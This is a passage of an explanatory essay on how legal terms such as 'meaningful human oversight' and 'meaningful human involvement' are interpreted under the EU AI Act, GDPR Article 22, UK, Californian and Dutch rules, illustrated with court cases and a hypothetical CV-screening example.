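# How governance terms such as "meaningful human oversight" are interpreted and applied in AI regulation

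## How a general term in an AI law gets a working meaning

Lawmakers, regulators and their advisers use the phrase "meaningful human oversight" for the part people should keep in running AI systems. Human oversight is a person's ability to monitor a running system and to disregard, override or stop it. "Meaningful" is harder to define, because a person can have a stop button without ever being in a position to know when to press it. AI laws contain many such open-ended terms, which are legal terms that need case-by-case judgement to apply. For example, oversight must be "effective", a remaining risk "acceptable" and a person's involvement in a decision "meaningful". Before an engineer or a personnel manager can act on one of these terms, somebody has to supply an operational definition, which states what someone must do or measure to satisfy it.

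On 16 November 2026, two bodies that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement on AI. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), by the small American nonprofit DG Humana, quotes the statement's call for "meaningful human oversight". The statement's abstract, printed in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, asks for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards wherever a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. It gives no test for whether oversight is meaningful, though this is no great fault in advice that isn't binding. DG Humana raised a fair question about whether the advisers want to protect the agency of the operator, the overseer or the person about whom the system decides. The answer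 affects what one would build, because an overseer needs time and a readable screen, while a rejected applicant needs some way to object.

### Why legislators leave the terms open

The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), put the difference between two kinds of law down to timing. With a rule, lawmakers settle the content before anyone acts. With an open-ended term, a judge or an official settles much of it afterwards. (Kaplow's own word for the second kind is "standard", which in EU product law means a technical document, so "open-ended term" is the safer name.)

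A town that wants a peaceful park can post a sign saying "No vehicles" or one saying "No unreasonable disturbance". The first takes more thought to write, for instance about ambulances and delivery vans, but is easy to apply because anybody can read it. The second is quick to write but leaves every visitor, every warden and eventually a magistrate to work out what it forbids. Kaplow's argument can be put as arithmetic. If a rule costs F more to draft than an open-ended term and saves c each time it is applied, the rule is cheaper once there are more than F/c cases. A rule therefore suits frequent, similar conduct, while an open-ended term suits conduct that is rare or very varied.

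The park sign comes from the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it to show that applying a rule also takes judgement. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle or a child's electric toy car is one. General words have a core of settled cases and an edge where someone has to choose, which Hart called their "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He gave two reasons for it: legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are therefore partly unsettled too. The council that wanted quiet never had to decide whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in the toy car. In some fields, Hart added, legislators see from the start that cases will vary too much for one uniform rule, so they enact a very general requirement, such as a duty to provide a "safe system of work", and leave the detail to a body that knows the trade.

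EU legislators did much the same with AI. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, explained the problem in a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Oversight measures range from technical aids that help a person understand an output, to the design of the user interface, to staff training, and it may not be possible to foresee and prescribe the right ones for every system. A tool that sorts job applications, for example, needs very different oversight from a component of a surgical robot. Kaplow's reasoning, however, supports setting out the detail in advance, because a single hiring tool can score many thousands of applicants, and a company that does not know what the law demands faces that uncertainty in each of those decisions. The EU enacted the open-ended term and commissioned others to supply the detail later.

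### From the statute to the courtroom

The statute, here the EU's AI Act of 2024, is at the top of the chain. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decide its wording, which is legally binding. The Act's strictest product requirements apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples: software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product. The Act places duties on the provider, the organisation that supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but a provider cannot tell from the article how much oversight is enough.

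Regulators then publish guidance. The Commission has issued guidelines, with legal explanations and practical examples, on which practices the Act bans and what counts as an AI system. Companies can learn from such guidance how the regulator reads the law, but a court may read it differently.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is an unusually clear example of turning a general duty into a list of tasks. In one measure of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots, providers commit to defining and allocating four responsibilities for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The analysis considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the measure. It also draws on two general principles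 of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (a provision should have practical effect), and compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist. The checklist makes the duty clearer, but a company might work through it and forget the purpose it was derived from.

Some guidance becomes binding. From December 2027, certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and the Commission has drafted a template for these assessments. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version. The wording of the template's questions will therefore determine much of what "assessing" means.

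The next step down is the technical standard, in which a standards body sets out detailed requirements. The Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including human oversight, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. Its members come from industry, academia and civil society, and experts apply to join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials observe the meetings. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks its substance against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

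A provider does not have to follow a technical standard, but if it follows a cited one, it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, the burden of disproving conformity then falls on public authorities. An annex to each cited standard will map its clauses to the requirements in the Act. For most practical purposes, a committee of experts therefore comes close to deciding what an open-ended term requires of a provider, although authorities can rebut the presumption. The code of practice for general-purpose models carries no such presumption.

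The contents of the standard therefore matter. The Joint Research Centre wanted the oversight standard to specify how providers choose, implement and test their oversight measures, with criteria for judging whether the measures reduce risk. It noted that a document made up only of recommendations cannot support the presumption. It also warned that the standard could end up serving a different purpose from the law. Existing international work on AI mostly protects the objectives of the organisation using the system, so a "risk" might be a lawsuit or a failed project, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of individuals. Similarly, the Commission does not rely on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act requires.

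Public scrutiny can suffer as well, because outsiders find it much harder to learn who argued for which clause in a technical committee than in Parliament, which debates statutes in the open. An earlier European Ombudsman document describes a complainant's exchanges with the Commission in January 2025 about the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of expert backgrounds in JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on the same subject, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

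Providers and deployers still have to turn laws and standards into daily work. The provider's designers decide what the overseer will see on the screen, and the deployer's managers decide who does the overseeing, with what training and for how long. Their instructions bind only the staff, and outsiders rarely see them. DG Humana offers an invented but plausible case in which a housing clerk receives a ranked list of applicants each morning, with a one-line reason beside every name. The clerk may change any placement but has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. The employer could satisfy a requirement that the overseer be able to override the system and still leave the clerk too little time to use that power well. Companies' own procedures can also influence what regulators and judges come to accept as compliance.

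An auditor may then compare the procedure with the standard or the law. Under the Act, a provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. The provider itself assesses most stand-alone systems, while an outside body licensed for the task assesses many regulated products. Even if the result is favourable, an authority can reach the opposite view later. The weakness of an audit is that it relies on what leaves a record. In the housing office, an auditor could confirm that the override button works and that the clerk attended a training course, but would find it much harder to establish whether she thinks during the twelve seconds.

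The courts interpret the term last. National judges apply the Act, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what its terms mean. Their rulings are binding, unlike the guidance, the procedure or the audit. But courts rule only on disputes that someone brings, usually years after the event, and a ruling on credit scoring may leave employers unsure what the term requires in recruitment. Still, each ruling makes the next case easier to predict. Kaplow observed that an open-ended term becomes more like a rule as precedents accumulate and people can look up the answer before they act. Regulators and standards bodies then revise their own texts to match the rulings.

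### The AI Act's revised calendar

For human oversight under the AI Act, most of this chain does not exist yet. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the high-risk standards in April and August 2025, according to the updated version of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Joint Research Centre had already reported in 2024 that committee members were struggling to agree on the scope of new work. The first standard to be cited, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management at providers; the Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard on human oversight is a draft dated September 2026, listed in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards institute. The draft applies across sectors and is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put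 them into service. Providers cannot use it to claim a presumption of conformity for human oversight until the Commission cites a finished version.

The EU amended the Act before its main duties took effect, partly because the standards were missing. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets out the new dates for those duties, which are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are finished.

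| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, apart from the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Added bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

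Some systems will remain outside the oversight duty even after December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that stand-alone systems already on the market by then fall under the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could buy a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the tool having to meet the Act's design requirements.

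So nobody has yet been in a position to break Article 14, and no authority or court has judged anyone under it. Evidence of how terms like "effective" and "meaningful" work in practice comes mostly from older or neighbouring fields: data protection law, hiring law, weapons policy and the safety documents that AI companies write for themselves. That evidence bears on three questions. The first is what the people who must apply the terms take them to mean, the second is whether organisations act on that meaning, and the third is what makes people keep to a definition, especially where no regulator enforces it.

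## Meaningful human involvement: when a decision counts as automated

Data protection law regulated automated decisions long before any AI statute did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect in May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan meets this test, but a film recommendation almost never does. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, regulators and the EU Court of Justice treat it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a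 law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank's software rejects a loan application and sends the letter, the bank needs one of the article's exceptions. If a loan officer considers the file and then refuses the loan, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does. Human involvement here means a person's part in making an individual decision. It differs from human oversight under the AI Act, which concerns control over a running system. On a literal reading of "solely", a bank could easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" under each rejection, because the employee would have taken some part in the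 decision.

The word "meaningful" does not appear in Article 22. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities, added it in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's output, with no actual influence on the result, does not count as meaningful involvement.

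In a 2019 blog post, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gave two reasons why a reviewer with full authority might still contribute nothing: automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and models that nobody can interpret. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) inferred that if people cannot trace how a machine-learning system gets from its data to its output, perhaps nobody can supply the involvement the ICO had in mind. Many such systems would then count as solely automated, however many reviewers the organisation employed. This conclusion is probably too strong, because a loan officer who reads an applicant's accounts can form her own view without knowing how the model weighted them. She does, however, need to know what kinds of mistake the model makes so that she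 can tell when to distrust it.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down a loan applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

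The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were worried that people would lose protection if only the lender's step counted, because SCHUFA would owe no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender would owe one but not know how the score was calculated. The Dutch government told its parliament in a letter that Article 22 can therefore apply even where a human takes the final decision.

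This changed the question from whether a person took part to how much the outcome depended on the score. The Court did not say how much dependence is "strong". The ruling covers a lender that refuses nearly everyone below a threshold, but it is much less clear whether it covers one whose staff depart from the score in a fifth of cases. The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change or reject, would be obvious evidence, though no judge has set a figure.

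Several later cases also concern credit scores. In a February 2025 dispute over a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists others. Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual calculations in November 2025. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

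### Uber, Ola and the burden of showing a human role

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola with the support of a drivers' union. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the court that its software only flagged suspicious patterns and that a specialist team then investigated and decided. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that its employees' part was more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before their accounts were deactivated. In the Ola case, the court treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions.

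In the Uber ruling, the court found that naming a team and describing a procedure was not enough to prove human involvement. A company that relies on human involvement has to be able to prove what its people did in the particular case, which is hard to do years later if nobody kept a record.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced a far larger fine against Uber, of €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had closed accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. PPC Land calculates that the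 fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The authority has not said how much of the fine relates to each breach.

The Dutch regulator's fine against Uber rests on the "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Because nobody was involved, the regulator did not need to ask whether the involvement was meaningful, and the decision gives little help to a company that employs reviewers and wants to know whether they do enough. PPC Land therefore overstates the fine's significance when it presents it as the moment the authority turned its guidance on human intervention into enforcement. Uber disputes the facts. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes a spokesperson who said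 that the company's policies include human reviews. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

### An amendment still under negotiation

The Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, but the EU has not yet done so. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It would recast the right as a statement of when organisations may automate decisions. It would also loosen the contract exception, so that an organisation could rely on it even where a human could have taken the same decision. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

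Member states resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A later draft, from May, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), goes back to describing the article as a right but seems to keep the looser reading of the contract exception. The Council settled its negotiating position in October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explained that talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Both the Council's and the Commission's versions keep the word "solely", so the argument about what counts as human involvement would continue under either text.

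### The UK's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Article 22A writes the regulators' word "meaningful" into the statute. A decision now counts as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying that test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Under Article 22B, organisations can base automated decisions on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only under narrow conditions, and they cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes Parliament has approved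 in advance. Otherwise they may automate significant decisions on any lawful basis if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell people about the decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under Article 22D, a minister can declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, and so could settle the question for CV screening, for example, without another Act.

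The ICO describes the result as a "right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). The human's role still determines whether these articles apply, but they restrict an organisation much less than the old Article 22 did. An employer without an exception used to have to stop or involve a human, whereas now it can usually continue if it offers the safeguards.

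Parliament did not define "meaningful", so the ICO has tried to. Its draft guidance of 31 March 2026 includes a chapter on the statutory test, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). For involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
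- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions involve no human. The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision. Entering the data does not count, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before anyone's case comes up. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part, which looks like sensible advice in any country after the Amsterdam ruling.

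The examples are less demanding than the list. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, without saying whether the manager asked why the employee was late or knew how often the system makes mistakes. An employer could therefore follow the example and still not meet the criteria on the list. In the opposite example, a bank raises customers' credit limits automatically and has someone look at a case only if the customer complains. This counts as solely automated because the person gets involved only after the decision has been made.

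Most of this continues the ICO's earlier position. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* identifies the greater emphasis on the reviewer's own capacity as new. The final version of the draft guidance has not appeared, so it is too early to say which of its tests will change. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the ICO's *ADM Guidance Consultation* (2026), and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November on online advertising, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

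The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance will feed into a forthcoming statutory code of practice. The ICO is still collecting material for the code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports a call for evidence on AI agents that covers logging and who is legally responsible for an agent's use of data.

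### Four definitions side by side

California has a similar definition, but unlike the European guidance, it is law. The state's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that use it for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

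The Dutch authority took a more practical approach. It consulted on draft guidance in March 2025 and published the final version that July, as announced in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance is mainly a set of prompts for organisations about their reviewers, screens and procedures. Many respondents wanted something firmer. The authority's summary of the replies, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), records requests for clear definitions, practical examples and an explanation of what a "decision" is. Several respondents also asked about the document's legal status. The guidance is not binding, but the authority has since cited it in a letter telling the tax administration what it expects.

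The table compares these texts with the EU guidelines of 2018. "Authority" here means that the organisation permits the reviewer to depart from the system's output, and "ability to change the outcome" means that the reviewer can do so in practice.

| Element | EU guidelines (2018) | ICO draft (2026) | California rules (from 2027) | Dutch guidance (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Authority to make or change it | Genuine authority to overrule the system |
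| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Enough knowledge to judge the output critically |
| Information | All relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Relevant information in a usable form |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but review must precede the effect | No minimum | No fixed minimum, but a warning about time pressure |
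| Ability to change the outcome | Actual influence on the result | Review while change is still possible | Analysis must be able to change the decision | Reviewer departs from the output when warranted |

The four texts agree closely on authority, which is also the easiest element to supply because a manager can grant it in one line of a job description. Their coverage of time is the weakest. None of them sets a minimum review time, which is reasonable, since ten minutes may be generous for a late-attendance warning and far too short for a refusal of disability benefit. But even a reviewer with authority, training and a full file cannot do much in twelve seconds, and only the Dutch guidance addresses work pressure directly.

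### Two thousand applicants, fifty of them read

In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 2,000 applications for one job, and software scores and ranks the CVs. The recruiter sees only the top 50, reads each one carefully, ignoring the scores, and chooses somebody. The other 1,950 applicants get a rejection. Her work on the 50 would satisfy any of the definitions, assuming she has the training, but it is unclear whether a human decided anything about the other 1,950.

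The employer's best argument is that there was only one decision, whom to hire, and that a person made it. It might add that a human set the cut-off at 50, so the software merely applied her rule. The ICO's draft answers the second point. When a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, its till only applies that decision. A decision in the regulator's sense involves some evaluation of personal information. A filter that removed everyone without a required driving licence would be close to the till. A ranking evaluates each applicant against the others, so the software determines which 50 pass, even though a human chose the number.

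The argument that there was a single decision fails for a similar reason. The ICO applies its criteria to each decision "about a person", and counts recruitment without meaningful human involvement among the decisions with significant effects. Nobody assessed the 51st-ranked application or considered the applicant's data. The recruiter may have been allowed to scroll further down, but she did not. Reading a random sample of 100 rejected CVs would be a good idea and might reveal a fault in the ranking, but 1,850 people would still have had no human review.

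The SCHUFA judgment supports the same conclusion, because the outcome for everyone below the cutoff depends entirely on the score. If an outside company calculates the ranking for its own purposes, as SCHUFA does, that company might itself be the decision-maker. If it only processes data on the employer's instructions, the employer remains responsible. Under the Amsterdam court's approach, the employer would also have to prove that a human played a role, and it would have no notes, reviewer or conversation to offer as evidence for these 1,950 people.

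California's rules lead to the same classification. The recruiter may know how to interpret the output and have authority to change it, but she has not analysed the output for the applicants she never saw. The consequences are lighter, however. The employer must give notice before using the tool and answer requests for access. It does not have to let applicants opt out if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

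The Dutch authority's advice on automated risk selection does not cover the employer's hiring software. As ministers summarised the advice for the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, such selection needs no special legislation if any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human involvement. A tax office may therefore let software pick out returns for an inspector to examine, and taxpayers whose returns are not picked are left alone. The hiring software also picks out files for a human to examine, but it harms the applicants it passes over, who miss out on the job without any human involvement.

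So only 50 of the 2,000 applicants had a human decision. Article 22 and its successors deal with software judging people by their data, and do not guarantee that a person will read every CV. The result may seem harsh on the employer, since no law ever obliged recruiters to read them all, and a recruiter with a pile of paper CVs may well have stopped at number 300. An employer that drew 50 names from a hat would also leave 1,950 CVs unread, but unlike the software it would not have evaluated anybody, and on the ICO's draft definition it would probably not have made a decision about the applicants in the relevant sense.

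The EU's 2018 guidelines give a similar example, in which a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications, and accept that fully automated sifting may be necessary to draw up a shortlist. The regulators thus treated the sift as a solely automated decision and looked for an exception to permit it. An employer with 2,000 applications would find it harder to argue that automation was necessary, because one person could read them all in 100 hours at three minutes each.

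### Paying for reviewers or allowing challenges

Those 100 hours raise a serious objection to strict tests. They take up two and a half weeks of one person's work, and a bored reviewer may do nothing more than agree with the ranking 1,990 times. A firm under pressure will look for something cheaper. One person working at twelve seconds a file, the pace of the housing clerk in DG Humana's example, could get through all 2,000 in under seven hours, with full authority to change any result. The applicants would be no better off than before, and might be worse off, because once the firm can claim that a human took each decision, it no longer owes them the notice, explanation and right to contest that come with an automated one.

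The UK lets firms automate openly and gives people a way to object. If one in twenty of the 1,950 rejected applicants asked for a review, a recruiter would have about 98 cases. At twenty minutes each, they would take about 33 hours, a third of the time needed to read every CV, and the recruiter would spend those hours on people who think something went wrong. Firms would also have less reason to add a human role for show, though they would still have some, since the safeguards apply only to decisions that count as automated. The EU would move part of the way towards this approach if it adopted the Commission's looser contract exception, because the fact that a recruiter could have read the CVs would no longer rule out automation.

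This depends on people knowing that software rejected them and being willing to complain, and neither is safe to assume. PPC Land reports that in a survey for the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. Employers may be no better informed. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many were probably taking solely automated decisions. A firm that does not think it is automating will not tell applicants how to object. A review can also come too late, because the employer may have filled the post by the time anyone looks at the complaint.

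The case for a right to challenge is therefore stronger where a mistake is easy to notice and undo, as with a frozen bank account, than in recruitment, where a rejected applicant seldom knows what the other applicants offered. Even with a right to challenge, "meaningful" still needs a definition, because whoever handles those 98 complaints can approve the original ranking without examining it, just as a reviewer could have done beforehand. To examine it properly, they would need the same authority, knowledge and time as that reviewer.

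## Effective human oversight in the EU AI Act and its technical standards

A person can take part in every decision a system makes without having any control over it, like a loan officer who clicks "approve" on each of the system's refusals. Conversely, someone who monitors warehouse robots on a dashboard takes part in almost none of their decisions but can stop a robot that goes wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these roles by what happens when the person does nothing.

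If the process produces no decision unless the person acts, the person is a "gate", more commonly called a human in the loop. If decisions go ahead by default but the person can prevent, change or override them, the person is a "switch", or a human on the loop. A gate is a form of human involvement, which is the subject of Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 of the AI Act is about human oversight, and according to Baum and Laux it calls for a switch.

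Baum and Laux argue that an overseer needs systematic preparation as well as a switch, and must be in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene, so that the risks from the AI fall substantially. They concede that it is very hard to say how large this reduction must be, because nobody knows in advance what counts as safe enough. Still, they think a well-prepared overseer who examines few decisions may protect people better than a clerk who approves all of them unread.

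DG Humana's housing clerk, who has forty minutes for two hundred names, is a good borderline case. If no placement takes effect until she presses "release", she is a gate, even if she presses it without reading anything. She is a switch if the list goes out after forty minutes unless she stops it, although her screen, the time she has and quite possibly her effect on the applicants are the same. Her employer could find out which she is by checking whether the letters still go out on a day when she is absent.

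The distinction passes this test, but it reveals little about how well anyone is protected, since one software setting moves the clerk from one category to the other. She spends twelve seconds on each name, so in neither version is she an overseer or meaningfully involved. Baum and Laux are unclear here. They treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate, yet they class decisions "released only after batch review" as oversight, which is consistent only if the batch is released whether or not the reviewer approves it.

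One person can also hold both roles. Baum and Laux see this as a design problem, because someone whose job is to keep the process moving is badly placed to question it. They suggest having a second person review patterns across many decisions. In the housing office, a supervisor could check every month whether disabled applicants repeatedly rank near the bottom of the list, a pattern the clerk would be unlikely to notice.

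### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The amending law of July 2026 postponed Article 14 but did not change its wording (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Paragraph 1 sets out the general duty to design systems, expressly including their user interfaces, for effective oversight while they are in use.

Paragraph 2 comes closest to providing a test for "effectively". Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It must address risks from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A company that sells CV-sorting software can foresee that busy recruiters will read only the top of the list, so its safeguards should not depend on recruiters reading all of it.

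Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider builds some of them into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 then sets out what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
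- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A CV-sorting tool can reach a "safe state" by simply stopping. Defining one for an insulin pump is harder because suddenly cutting off a patient's insulin is dangerous, so the provider might have to make the pump fall back on a fixed background dose.

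Providers must enable these five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". The phrase is better read as adjusting how far each ability must go than as allowing a provider to leave one out, for example because tools for interpreting the output would cost too much. An overseer who does not understand the output could hardly know when to override it, so oversight would not be effective under paragraph 1. Proportionality can also make the requirements stricter, since paragraph 3 links the measures to the level of risk. No court has yet ruled on either reading.

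Paragraph 4 concerns what overseers are able to do, not whether they do it. If an overseer overrides nothing in a year, the system may be excellent or the overseer may have stopped checking its output, and the provider could have met its duty in either case.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Because the deployer needs their confirmation to act, Baum and Laux's claim that an overseer is never a necessary link in the decision does not describe all of Article 14, though they do not claim to define the Act's terms.

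The word "separately" matters because it affects how many false matches get through. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten and the two work independently, one in a hundred gets through. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, the rate stays at one in ten, despite the expense of a second reviewer.

EU or national law can exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person rule if it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exemption could remove the check where people need it most.

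### The deployer's part

*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German association of electrical engineers (VDE), summarises the deployer's duties under Article 26. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. Where they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If a risk or malfunction appears, they must suspend use.

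An employer that buys a CV-sorting tool would therefore have to choose an overseer, train her and allow her to depart from the tool's ranking. Article 26 also requires "necessary support", which could reasonably include enough time, though the article sets no minimum. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. This freedom makes sense because a software company cannot schedule another firm's staff, but it also lets the employer decide how many applications the overseer must review.

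The July amendments weakened the related duty on "AI literacy". Organisations must now take measures to support it among their staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent, so an employer could not use the weaker literacy rule to justify assigning an incompetent one.

### Being aware of automation bias

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not expressly require anyone to reduce that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that overseers can be aware of the bias and still be affected by it.

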